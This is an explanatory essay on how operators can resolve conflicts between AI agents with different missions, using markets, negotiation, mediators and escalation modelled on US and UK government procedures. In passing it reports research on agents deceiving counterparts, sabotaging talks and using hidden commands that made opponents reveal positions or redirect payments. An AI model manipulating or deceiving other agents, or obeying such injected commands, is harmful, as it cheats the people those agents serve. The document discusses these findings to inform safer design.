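Some proposals would replace the arbiter's sum with a market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine AI agents that spend a virtual currency on behalf of their users. Everyone starts with the same amount, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

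The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for a fair division. A division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better, and that people without agents would be left out. They also discuss the "price of fairness", the total benefit lost by requiring a fair division. In the corridor, choosing R over P to help the worst-off mission gives up 9 of 195 points, or about 5%.

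A single operator can avoid the problem of unequal ability by running every mission on the same model. Other parts of the proposal fit mission agents less well. People have a claim to equal budgets because they count equally, but it isn't obvious that traffic and ambulances count equally. If the city split its transport mission into one for buses and one for cars, equal budgets would double transport's spending power even if residents' needs stayed the same. The envy test also assumes that each participant receives something different, but all three missions get the same road plan.

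Auctions suit things that agents can use separately, such as computing time or the next ten minutes of a traffic signal. They also let an agent save its currency for decisions that matter to its mission, so an agent that keeps losing can eventually win. But an ambulance shouldn't wait at a red light because its agent has spent its budget, so emergencies need a hard limit outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that markets can move faster than people can react, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse.

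They also propose "mission economies", markets designed to direct large amounts of computing and effort towards a shared goal. Agents could discover cheap ways to cut pollution that no planner had thought of. But someone would still have to decide how much pollution matters, by choosing how much currency to issue for cleaner air and how much for faster ambulances. Those amounts would affect the outcome much as the weights in a sum do, and the city would have to defend them to residents in the same way.

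## Letting the agents negotiate, directly or through a mediator

A formula can only choose among plans that somebody has already listed and scored. Agents that negotiate can also propose new plans, and they can accept one without scoring all its effects. The operator can let them talk directly or through a mediator, which proposes compromises but cannot impose them. Researchers have tried both, mostly in simulation, and found that the agents usually reach an agreement, though not always a good one.

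### What agents can gain by talking

Negotiation is most useful when an agent knows something it can't share. Suppose only the ambulance agent may read patients' records, and those records show that delays do the most harm at two junctions. The agent could propose a version of Q with a clear lane for ambulances at those junctions, without showing anyone the records. No formula could have picked this plan, because it wasn't in the table. If it scored 70 for transport, 62 for clean air and 70 for ambulances, it would be at least as good as Q and R for every mission.

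A mission may also include things that its score leaves out. The clean-air agent might be told to protect a school playground without anyone having agreed how many points a playground is worth. In a negotiation, the agent can refuse a plan that sends lorries past the school and explain why. The agents still weigh the playground against journey times when they accept or reject a plan, but that judgement will be harder for officials to check than a weight in a formula.

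Agents can also trade, each giving way on the matters it cares less about. Suppose the city had two identical corridors, and the transport and ambulance agents agreed on P for one and S for the other. Compared with R on both corridors, transport would gain 8 points on average and ambulances 15.5, but clean air would lose 22. If a majority can decide, those two agents can impose this deal on the clean-air agent. If every agent must consent, the clean-air agent can block it, but any agent can also block a deal that the other two badly need.

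### How the fallback sets bargaining power

An agent can bargain harder if it has less to lose when the talks fail. In the corridor example, each mission gets 30 if the talks fail, and Q is the choice under the Nash formula. Suppose a new law lets the clean-air agent restrict traffic by itself, which guarantees it 55 without a deal. It will refuse P and S, which would give it 35 and 45. Q's product falls to 40 × 5 × 30 = 6,000 and R's to 32 × 7 × 32 = 7,168, so R, the clean-air agent's favourite, becomes the choice.

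A better fallback could win either of the other agents its favourite too, although each would need a higher one. A dash marks a plan that the agent with the better fallback would refuse:

| Better fallback | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Clean air, 55 | – | 6,000 | 7,168 | – | R |
| Ambulances, 57 | 1,050 | 3,600 | 5,120 | 5,700 | S |
| Transport, 65 | 5,250 | 4,500 | – | – | P |

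This gives agents a reason to act before the talks start. The transport agent could retime the signals so that it gets 65 instead of 30 if the talks fail. The operator should therefore stop agents from acting alone on anything under negotiation, and should itself decide what happens if the talks fail.

Choosing a fallback isn't easy. If the city announced that it would build P unless the agents agreed on something else, the transport agent would refuse every alternative. A poor fallback gives all three agents a reason to settle, but residents get that poor outcome if the talks fail. The city could instead say that an official will decide if the agents don't agree. The agents would then bargain over what they expect the official to choose, and if each expects the official to take its side, they may never settle.

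Bargaining power also depends on patience, since an agent that loses more from each round of delay has more reason to give in. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompt told both sides how much value each would lose per round. Those figures explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, counting only variation due to the factors the experiment controlled.

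An operator can therefore shift the balance between missions unintentionally. For example, telling the ambulance agent that every minute counts may make it concede too much. Telling an agent to act patient isn't always best, though, because the best setting in these tests varied with the model and the role.

### A cost agent and a resilience agent on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares direct talks, a mediator and a fixed rule in a conflict between two missions. The experiment used a simulated power network at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. A cost agent had to supply electricity cheaply, while a resilience agent had to keep diesel and battery charge in reserve for emergencies. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and competed for control of the same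 two diesel generators and two batteries.

The researchers used one hour of a synthetic day, when grid electricity was expensive. The cost agent wanted to run the generators at their full 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts. The resilience agent wanted the generators off and the batteries charging at 0.3375 megawatts. Averaging the two plans would have meant running the generators at half power and leaving the batteries idle.

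Neither agent had to reveal its objective. Each had a tool that calculated its ideal settings, and another that found the least harmful way for it to move a chosen distance towards the latest proposal. The researchers ran 20 trials of each way of settling the conflict:

- In direct talks, the agents exchanged offers until they agreed.
- In mediated talks, another language model collected their proposals and suggested compromises, giving more weight to the agent that had been more flexible.
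- Under the rule, a program calculated the weights and compromises by a fixed formula. If the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, its last proposal took effect.

The scores run from 0, the worst possible result for an agent, to 1, the best:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent | Sum | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct talks | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
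| Rule | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 0.07 |
| Splitting the difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three methods gave both agents a better result than splitting the difference, because the agents found a trade. The resilience agent's objective treated a megawatt from a generator the same as a megawatt from a battery, but the batteries mattered more to the cost agent, so the cost agent could give up diesel and keep some of the battery power. In one trial of direct talks, the agents took five rounds to agree to turn both generators off and discharge the batteries at 0.099 and 0.136 megawatts.

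Poudel and colleagues also describe one randomly chosen trial of each of the other methods. The mediated talks took nine rounds. Under the rule, the agents reached no consensus in ten rounds. The cost agent kept asking to discharge the batteries, while the resilience agent kept asking to charge them and cut its flexibility setting from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 by the last. The program then imposed its final proposal, so in that trial it acted as an arbiter.

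Direct talks had the highest total, and the worse-off agent scored 0.60, higher than the worse-off agent did under either other method. With the mediator, the cost agent did barely better than it would have by splitting the difference. However, the researchers also calculated the Pareto-efficient outcomes centrally, and direct talks only matched or came close to them. An operator that can see both objectives could make the same calculation and skip the negotiation, although it would still have to choose among the efficient outcomes.

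### How the weighting rule works

In each round, the program averages the agents' latest proposals. It gives each agent this weight:

weight = (distance from the agent's starting position to the last compromise) ÷ (distance from its latest proposal to the last compromise)

Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and an agent that moves halfway to the compromise gets a weight of 2. Whether this rule rewards concessions depends on how many issues are in dispute.

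Suppose two agents disagree about one number. One starts at 0 and the other at 10, so the first compromise is 5. If the agent at 0 moves to 4, its distance from the compromise falls from 5 to 1 and its weight rises to 5. The other agent stays at 10 with a weight of 1. The new compromise is (5 × 4 + 1 × 10) ÷ 6, which is 5 again. Any other concession short of 5 gives the same result, because the agent's weight rises by the same factor that its distance falls. The cost agent was told that flexibility would earn it more weight, but on a single number the extra weight only offsets the concession.

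When two numbers are in dispute, the compromise can move. Suppose the agents start at (0, 0) and (10, 10), so the first compromise is (5, 5). The agent that wants zeros cares more about the first number, so it concedes on the second and proposes (0, 5). The other agent cares more about the second number, so it proposes (5, 10). Both proposals are equally far from (5, 5), so the agents have equal weights and the next compromise is (2.5, 7.5). Both agents prefer it, because each has gained 2.5 on the number it cares about more and lost 2.5 on the other.

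The rule therefore rewards an agent for conceding on the right issue, but the reward can be small. If the agent at (10, 10) had not conceded while the other did, the compromise would have been about (4.1, 7.1). By conceding, it gains only 0.4 on the second number and loses 1.6 on the first. Judged on that round alone, it should concede only if it cares almost four times as much about the second number as about the first. An agent that looks just one round ahead would often refuse, and the trade would fail.

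### Whether more structure makes the result fairer

Poudel and colleagues conclude that results become fairer and more consistent, but less efficient, as structure increases from direct talks to a mediator and then to a fixed rule. They call a trial fair if the two agents end up with similar scores.

The average scores don't show this improvement in fairness. The gap between the agents' averages is 0.07 for both direct talks and the rule, and it is largest, 0.12, with the mediator. The claim rests on a plot of single trials, in which the results of direct talks are widely scattered. Averages can hide unfairness within single trials. If one agent scored 0.9 and the other 0.3, and they swapped scores in the next trial, their averages would be equal.

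The claim could therefore be true of single trials, but there is little evidence for it. The typical gap within a trial can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, so it was at least 0.12 in the mediated trials. Poudel and colleagues don't report the typical gap for any of the three methods, so it's hard to say how much structure helped.

Which measure matters depends on how often the decision comes up. A grid operator sets generators and batteries every hour, so an agent's good and bad hours can balance out. A city chooses its corridor plan once and can't count on later decisions to make up for a bad result, so the scatter in results from direct talks would be a drawback. The experiment covered only one hour on one network and used two copies of a single model, so other agents might behave quite differently.

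### Getting to a valid agreement

Other experiments have observed how agents behave when the projects, products and markets are invented. In an early test, described in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six parties negotiate over five disputed issues in a project such as an airport. The parties included a developer, a funder with a veto, and environmentalists. Each had secret scores and a minimum it would accept. A deal had to satisfy at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, and only 55 of the 720 possible deals did.

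GPT-4 agents ended with a valid deal in 81% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals were valid, GPT-4's rate dropped to 30%. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 reproduction which found that ranking models by these games is less objective than it looks.

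The effect of the parties' roles may be more lasting. When the researchers told the developer's agent, which wrote the final proposal, to be greedy, the success rate fell from 81% to 27%. Giving the same instruction to a party that wanted limits on the project lowered it only to 57%. In another version, they told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating a chosen party, and that party ended up with a lower score, especially when the saboteur's interests matched those of the developer and the funder. An operator would be wise not to let a mission agent write the final proposal, and to think carefully before accepting a deal that one mission opposes.

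Newer models nearly always reach agreement. In Liang and Xu's experiment, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal, but the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical ideal of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about how delay reduces value, the extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the value available. A city would suffer a similar loss if its road stayed at the fallback during the talks.

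The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple program can catch such mistakes by comparing each side's result with its fallback before the deal takes effect. Even an operator with strong models should run this check, since it takes almost no effort.

### When one agent bargains better than another

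If the clean-air agent negotiates poorly, the city may get dirty air however good the agent's plans are. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that this can be hard to notice. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who couldn't step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

All the agents in that market used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out, about half the employees had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Officials who read only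 the final agreement might also miss that one mission had a weaker negotiator.

Running every mission on the same model may not be enough to make negotiations fair, because even identical agents can favour one role. When Liang and Xu had copies of one model bargain with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An operator can test for this by swapping the agents' negotiating roles, such as who makes the first offer, while keeping their missions the same.

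A language model may not be the best choice for haggling over a number. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models with two purpose-built negotiating programs in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargained over prices. The language models lost 32 of the 36 comparisons and won none. One completed only 2.5% of its possible matches because its replies kept exceeding a 90-second limit. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the strongest models might do better. Still, if two agents only need to agree on the length of a green light, a simple program is worth trying first.

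### First offers and unused knowledge

The first number in a negotiation often has too much influence. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery and warranty. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

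*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market run at Microsoft, where customers' agents chose among offers from restaurants and building contractors. The agents picked the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. In the corridor talks, the mission agent that replied fastest might similarly get its plan adopted. An operator can avoid this by collecting every agent's opening proposal before showing any of them.

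Agents also make poor use of what they know about each other. Cosentino and colleagues gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and ran 100 trials per condition. The agents understood the lists and often named the right priorities early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had a list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller used the list to give the buyer what it wanted, without asking for enough in return.

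This is worse for a firm that wants to win than for an operator that runs both agents. When both sides had lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and in a second set of trials the deals were closer to Pareto-efficient. A city could therefore tell its mission agents one another's priorities. It should also track how often talks fail, because in the second set the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%.

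Telling agents to bargain more methodically didn't help. Cosentino and colleagues made them state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer. Among agents with lists, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with feedback based on economic measures of how well an agent was doing, which substantially improved performance both in prompts and in training. Feedback may work better because the agent can use it to judge whether its approach is working, whereas the required statement only shapes the next offer.

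### Manipulation between agents

An agent may also get a better deal by tricking the other side. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over invented sales, leases and job offers. The entry that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of entries.

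Another entry did nearly as well through honest preparation. Its agent had to analyse its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started. It ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 1% for value created, and its opponents rated it highly. Friendly agents also reached more deals, but got less from each. Dominant agents got more from a deal and left less value for the two sides to share. The friendly style is probably the better default for an operator with several missions, provided the hard limits don't depend on the agent's firmness.

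It isn't clear how much such instructions matter with stronger models. In Project Deal, some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, and this had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. That experiment was far smaller than the competition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Newer models resist some forms of manipulation. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues had businesses try fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o send all its payments to the manipulative business. If an operator mixes strong and weak models, the mission with the weaker model may therefore have a second disadvantage because its agent is easier to manipulate.

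Agents may also lie without gaining anything. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents with private information were systematically dishonest but got no better deals for it. Training agents to bargain made them stronger negotiators but less honest. Training both sides together favoured sellers and lowered the total value compared with untrained agents. An operator should be careful about rewarding mission agents for their negotiating results, because this could make the agents tougher while making the city's plans worse.

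### Language models as mediators and coordinators

A mediator can deal with several of these problems. It can collect each side's proposals before the other sees them, share priorities without the data behind them, and suggest trades that neither side has thought of. Some evidence suggests that language models are good at proposing trades between people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI suggested significantly more trade-offs than the novices and was better at reducing negative emotion, but the evidence that it also helped people find larger joint gains was only marginal. Professional mediators might have done better than the novices, and reducing negative emotion is of little use when the parties are software.

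Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, describe a mediator for mobile networks, where one customer may want fast downloads and another short delays. Agoran limits how much the language models have to work out:

1. Each customer's agent states what it wants in ordinary language.
2. A retrieval system looks up the relevant regulations and contract terms.
3. An optimiser calculates three Pareto-efficient ways to share the network.
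4. The agents discuss the three offers with a mediator and settle on one, usually in a single round.
5. A separate set of checks scores each message for trustworthiness, and can issue warnings, fines or credits.

The researchers tested Agoran on a private 5G network, using recorded changes in radio conditions for moving vehicles. Compared with a fixed allocation, Agoran increased throughput by 37% for the customer who wanted speed and cut delays by 73% for the other, while using 8.3% less radio capacity. Almost any system that adapts to demand might beat a fixed allocation, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the negotiation, and most of it may have come from the optimiser.

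The design is still useful because every offer is feasible and efficient, so the agents can't agree on something wasteful or impossible. But they also can't invent a new plan like the one with the ambulance lanes. A city could allow new plans and still rule out wasteful or impossible ones by letting the agents suggest plans first and having an optimiser or simulator vet them before the talks begin.

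*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make the final decision, so the model acts as an arbiter. The system sets a ventilator for patients with severe lung failure. More pressure can get more oxygen into the blood but may injure the lungs, while gentler settings can let the blood become too acidic. One agent proposes settings for oxygen and another for breathing rate and volume, each in cautious, standard and aggressive versions. Three more agents, responsible for oxygen supply, lung protection and acid balance, then criticise the combinations. A coordinator reads the criticism and chooses a combination, and a separate agent audits each stage.

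The coordinator gives some of the three goals priority over others. When a patient's lungs are stiff, for example, it puts the mechanical safety limits ahead of correcting acidity. VentAgent outperformed standard control methods across 20 types of patient, but all the patients were simulated. VentAgent also records its reasons at each step, so a doctor can see which goal it gave lower priority. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the doctor still needs to compare them with the patient's readings.

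A model that mediates can have the same weaknesses as the agents it serves, such as favouring the first proposal it reads or following a command hidden in an agent's message. In the power-grid study, mediated talks had the lowest total score of the three methods. An operator should test its mediator against direct talks and a plain formula on the same cases, and keep the mediator only if it does better.

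For the corridor, the mediator could ask each agent privately which plans it would accept and what changes would make the others acceptable. A program would then check any proposed deal against the hard limits and the fallback. The talks need a deadline, because an agent with a good fallback has little reason to hurry. If the deadline passes, the mediator can send an official the last proposals and each agent's reasons for refusing them.

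## Deciding which conflicts people must settle

If talks over the corridor fail, an official has to choose the plan. The operator should decide in advance which other conflicts need escalation, which means the agents pass them to a named official to decide. Officials can't read every disagreement between agents that act within seconds, but some disagreements are too serious to leave to a formula or a bargain. Governments have long had a similar problem, because their agencies have separate missions and somebody has to make the final decision when they disagree.

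### Regulatory disputes that reach the president

A US agency that wants to issue a significant regulation first sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of the White House budget office. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) sets out how a disagreement moves upwards:

1. Each agency sends OIRA a yearly plan of its most important rules, and OIRA circulates it to other affected agencies within 10 days.
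2. An agency head who thinks another agency's plan may conflict with their own must promptly tell OIRA in writing. OIRA forwards the notice to the agency that wrote the plan and to the president's advisers.
3. When the draft rule is ready, OIRA normally has 90 days to review it. The budget director can add 30 days, and the agency head can also ask for more time.
4. If OIRA returns the draft, it must explain why in writing. An agency head who disagrees replies in writing.
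5. If OIRA's head can't settle the matter, section 7 of the order gives the decision to the president, or to the vice president if the president asks, working with the relevant agency head.

Only the budget director, the head of the agency issuing the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest can start the last step. The vice president has 60 days to prepare recommendations, but the president has no deadline for deciding. During this period, outsiders such as companies and campaigners who want to influence the president's advisers must write to them, and the letters go into the public file. OIRA also keeps a public log of who asked for a presidential decision and when.

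The agency generally can't publish the rule during the review. If OIRA misses its deadline without returning the draft, the agency may publish the rule, so OIRA formally can't block a rule by failing to act.

This procedure was still in force in late 2026. President Biden's 2023 order changed the review process, but President Trump revoked it, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. Trump's amendment of February 2025 extended the 1993 order to more agencies and did not change section 7. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule, received on 20 August 2026, on fees for foreign students' work training. Without an extension, OIRA had until 18 November to review it. Ninety days may be reasonable for a national regulation, but it is far too slow for most conflicts between AI agents.

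### Legal disputes and independent agencies

Agencies also disagree about what the law means and which of them has authority over a subject. President Carter's *Executive Order 12146* (Office of the Federal Register, 1979) encourages agencies to take these disputes to the attorney general. Agencies whose heads the president can dismiss at will must do this before going to court, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. The attorney general has no deadline for deciding. The order appears to still be in force.

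Until recently, neither order gave the president much control over independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss their leaders only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. In an opinion called *Extending Regulatory Review to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, the Justice Department argued that this protection alone didn't exempt the agencies from OIRA review. Trump acted on that view in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025). Independent agencies now send OIRA their significant rules. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) tracks the order's effect on another independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

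The 2025 order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. A government lawyer can't argue for a different reading in court without permission. This gives agencies one answer to a legal question, but it may prevent a judge from hearing that some government experts disagree.

The Supreme Court then ruled six to three in June 2026 that the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. On the same day, the Court declined to let Trump fire a Federal Reserve governor, the National Constitution Center reports. If lower courts apply the FTC ruling to other commissions, the president will be able to fire more agency heads at will. Those agency heads would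 then have to take their legal disputes to the attorney general before suing one another.

### An absolute limit and the committee that can lift it

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise a protected species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied the Act to stop the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, by six votes to three, because the dam would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had almost finished the dam, and Congress had spent over $100 million on it. The Court held that Congress had meant to save species "whatever the cost", so judges couldn't weigh the fish against the money.

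Congress responded later in 1978 by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can lift this hard limit for a particular project. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes its normal procedure. An applicant first has to complete a consultation with the federal wildlife agencies. The committee, which consists of six federal officials and one person from each affected state, must then find that:

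- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative
- its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action
- it has regional or national significance
- the applicant followed the rules and acted in good faith

Under the act, at least five members must vote for the exemption in person. If the project affects only one state, the committee has seven members, so any three can block an exemption. An exemption must also include measures to reduce the harm.

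The committee has decided very few cases:

| Year | Project | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Refused | Congress exempted the dam itself later that year |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Exempted, with conditions for whooping cranes | The builders completed the dam |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales in spotted owl habitat, Oregon | Exempted 13 | The next administration withdrew the request |
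| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Exempted | Opponents sued, and cases are pending |

The Tellico case shows how escalation can uncover information. The committee unanimously refused the exemption, in part because the dam's remaining benefits didn't justify the cost of finishing it. The supposed choice between a fish and a valuable dam arose partly from a bad investment. In the 1992 case, environmental groups alleged that White House staff had privately pressured committee members. An appeals court ruled in 1993 that the law forbids such private contacts.

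The 2026 exemption relied instead on a clause in the act that nobody had used before, which requires the committee to grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened domestic energy supplies during the war against Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). A judge refused to postpone the meeting, according to Newsday. On 31 March the committee met and approved the exemption within 15 minutes (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), by a unanimous vote (Greene, 2026).

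Drilling was still under way. In 2025, a federal wildlife agency had found that oil and gas work could threaten the survival of Rice's whales, of which it estimated only 51 remained. But it had also set out precautions that allowed the work to continue, and the Congressional Research Service says companies had been following them. Congress had designed the committee for conflicts with no acceptable compromise, but here one existed, and the official seeking the exemption was worried that courts might overturn it. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, although some protective measures remain.

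The courts have been slow to review the decision. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenges Hegseth's finding and the committee's vote. Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’* that in June a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit over the 2025 wildlife analysis because the exemption had made it moot. District judges dismissed three challenges to the exemption in November. Mike-DefendAnimals (2026) explains in *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* that the last of these rulings, on 23 November, decided only that such cases belong in appeals courts. Those rulings left the exemption's legality undecided almost eight months after the vote, and related cases were pending in the Fifth Circuit.

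If an operator lets an official lift a hard limit in an emergency, it should define that power narrowly. Otherwise, the official can use it to avoid a workable but inconvenient compromise.

Conflicts over species may be common despite the committee's short record. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, Malcom and Li (2015) examined 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015. About 92% ended at the informal stage. No consultation led the service to stop or extensively change a project on the grounds that it would jeopardise a species. Staff settled the ordinary cases, and none from that period reached the committee. The figures don't show whether the species were better off, and a project's sponsors may have dropped their worst ideas before consulting the service.

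### Collective agreement in the UK Cabinet

British ministers settle major disputes as a group. The *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the official guide to how the UK government works, says that a proposal needs collective agreement if, for instance, it affects several departments or departments can't resolve a disagreement about it. Departments first try to agree among themselves. If they can't, a minister can write to a Cabinet committee's members asking them to agree by a deadline, or the committee can meet. The hardest cases go to the full Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs.

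Ministers can argue freely in private, but once the Cabinet has decided, they must all defend the decision in public or resign. The Cabinet rarely votes. Instead, the prime minister sums up the discussion and can dismiss a minister who won't accept the result, and so has more influence than the other ministers.

A US president can decide a regulatory dispute after hearing from the agencies. In Britain, ministers who lose an argument in Cabinet share responsibility for the outcome, which gives them a reason to object early and look for a compromise they can defend. The public learns less about the argument, though, because Cabinet papers normally stay secret for about 20 years. An operator could have its AI agents object early too, but keep a public record, since the agents have no reputations to protect.

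### When conflict between agencies helps

Officials often treat disputes between agencies as a waste of time. Farber and O’Connell (2016), in *Agencies as Adversaries*, argue that some are useful, and that Congress and the White House often create them deliberately. They divide the relationships in which agencies clash into four types:

| Relationship | Power over the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
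| Hierarchy | One agency can veto or replace the other's decision | OIRA returns a draft rule |
| Soft hierarchy | One agency has some power over the other, with limits | A council of financial regulators asks an agency for stricter rules, and the agency must comply or explain its refusal to Congress |
| Advice and monitoring | One agency decides, and another can advise it or demand information | An advisory board comments on an agency's work |
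| Parallel authority | Both agencies claim the subject, or both must agree | Two regulators share the rules for financial derivatives |

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) sorts the ways Congress divides authority into four types. Congress may give several agencies the same function, give them closely related roles in one larger programme, have agencies with different main missions work on a common task, or forbid any action until all of them agree. The corridor agents fit the third type because they have different missions and a common task. If the city let each agent veto the plan, the arrangement would also fit the fourth.

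Conflict between agencies is informative when each notices effects that the others have no reason to look for. In 2016, the Federal Bureau of Investigation went to court to make Apple break into a mass shooter's iPhone. As Farber and O'Connell recount, the Defense Department worried that enemies could use the same techniques against the United States, and the State Department worried that China or Egypt could use them against their own citizens. An investigator focused on one phone might have missed both risks. The case for separate advocates is similar, except that these agencies already had their missions and nobody had to pay them to object.

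A record of the disagreement can also help a court check those in power. In 2011, the head of the Food and Drug Administration was ready to allow sales of a morning-after pill without a prescription to people of all ages, but the health secretary ordered the agency to refuse. A judge later examined evidence of the dispute, found "improper political influence", and ordered the agency to allow the sales.

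An agency that can't win the argument may stall. When the State Department wanted to release detainees from Guantánamo Bay, it needed the Defense Department to certify that security requirements were met. A former State Department official said that Pentagon staff would offer no counterargument, and "then nothing would happen". Equal votes can cause a similar problem. The Federal Election Commission has the same number of Democrats and Republicans and often deadlocks. Farber and O'Connell list slower action as a possible benefit of conflict, and it can be one when a mistake would be permanent. But delay also harms people, such as a detainee who stays in prison.

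Freeman and Rossi put more emphasis on coordination through consultation, written agreements and joint rules. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department worked together on vehicle standards. Freeman and Rossi also argue that sharing authority can make capture harder, because a lobby has to win over several agencies instead of one. But if every agency must agree, a lobby that wants to prevent a new rule needs to capture only one.

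These are mostly arguments from individual cases, so they don't show how often conflict improves a decision. But they suggest that a second agency is most useful when it must give reasons and has a deadline. The comply-or-explain arrangement for financial regulators could suit an AI agent that criticises another agent's plan, because it requires a reply without giving the critic a veto.

### What carries over to AI agents

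Much of the paperwork carries over easily. Agents can give written notice of a conflict, answer objections and log who contacted the decision-maker, all in seconds. An operator can also copy the rule that only certain parties may appeal.

The restraint people show in using these procedures doesn't carry over to AI agents. A cabinet secretary who appeals to the president over a small matter loses time and goodwill. An AI agent has no career, so unless the operator gives it a reason to be selective, it may appeal every loss or never appeal. The operator could limit routine appeals to, say, five per agent a day. Appeals about a risk to someone's rights or life shouldn't count towards the limit.

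An agent also has no electoral mandate. A minister who gives up cleaner air for faster traffic can point to an election, and voters can remove the minister's party at the next one. The clean-air agent has no authority of its own to make the same concession. The official who let it bargain has to answer for the result, so the operator should name that official before the agents start.

An agent also cannot sue the operator. When a human agency breaks the law, another agency can sometimes sue it, and outside groups often can. Residents who object to an AI system's decision therefore need a way to start a review themselves. Section 7 of Executive Order 12866 does not let outsiders request a review, but they can comment on a proposed rule and may be able to challenge the final one in court. A city that copied this exclusion without those other protections would leave people on the side streets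 with nobody to represent them.

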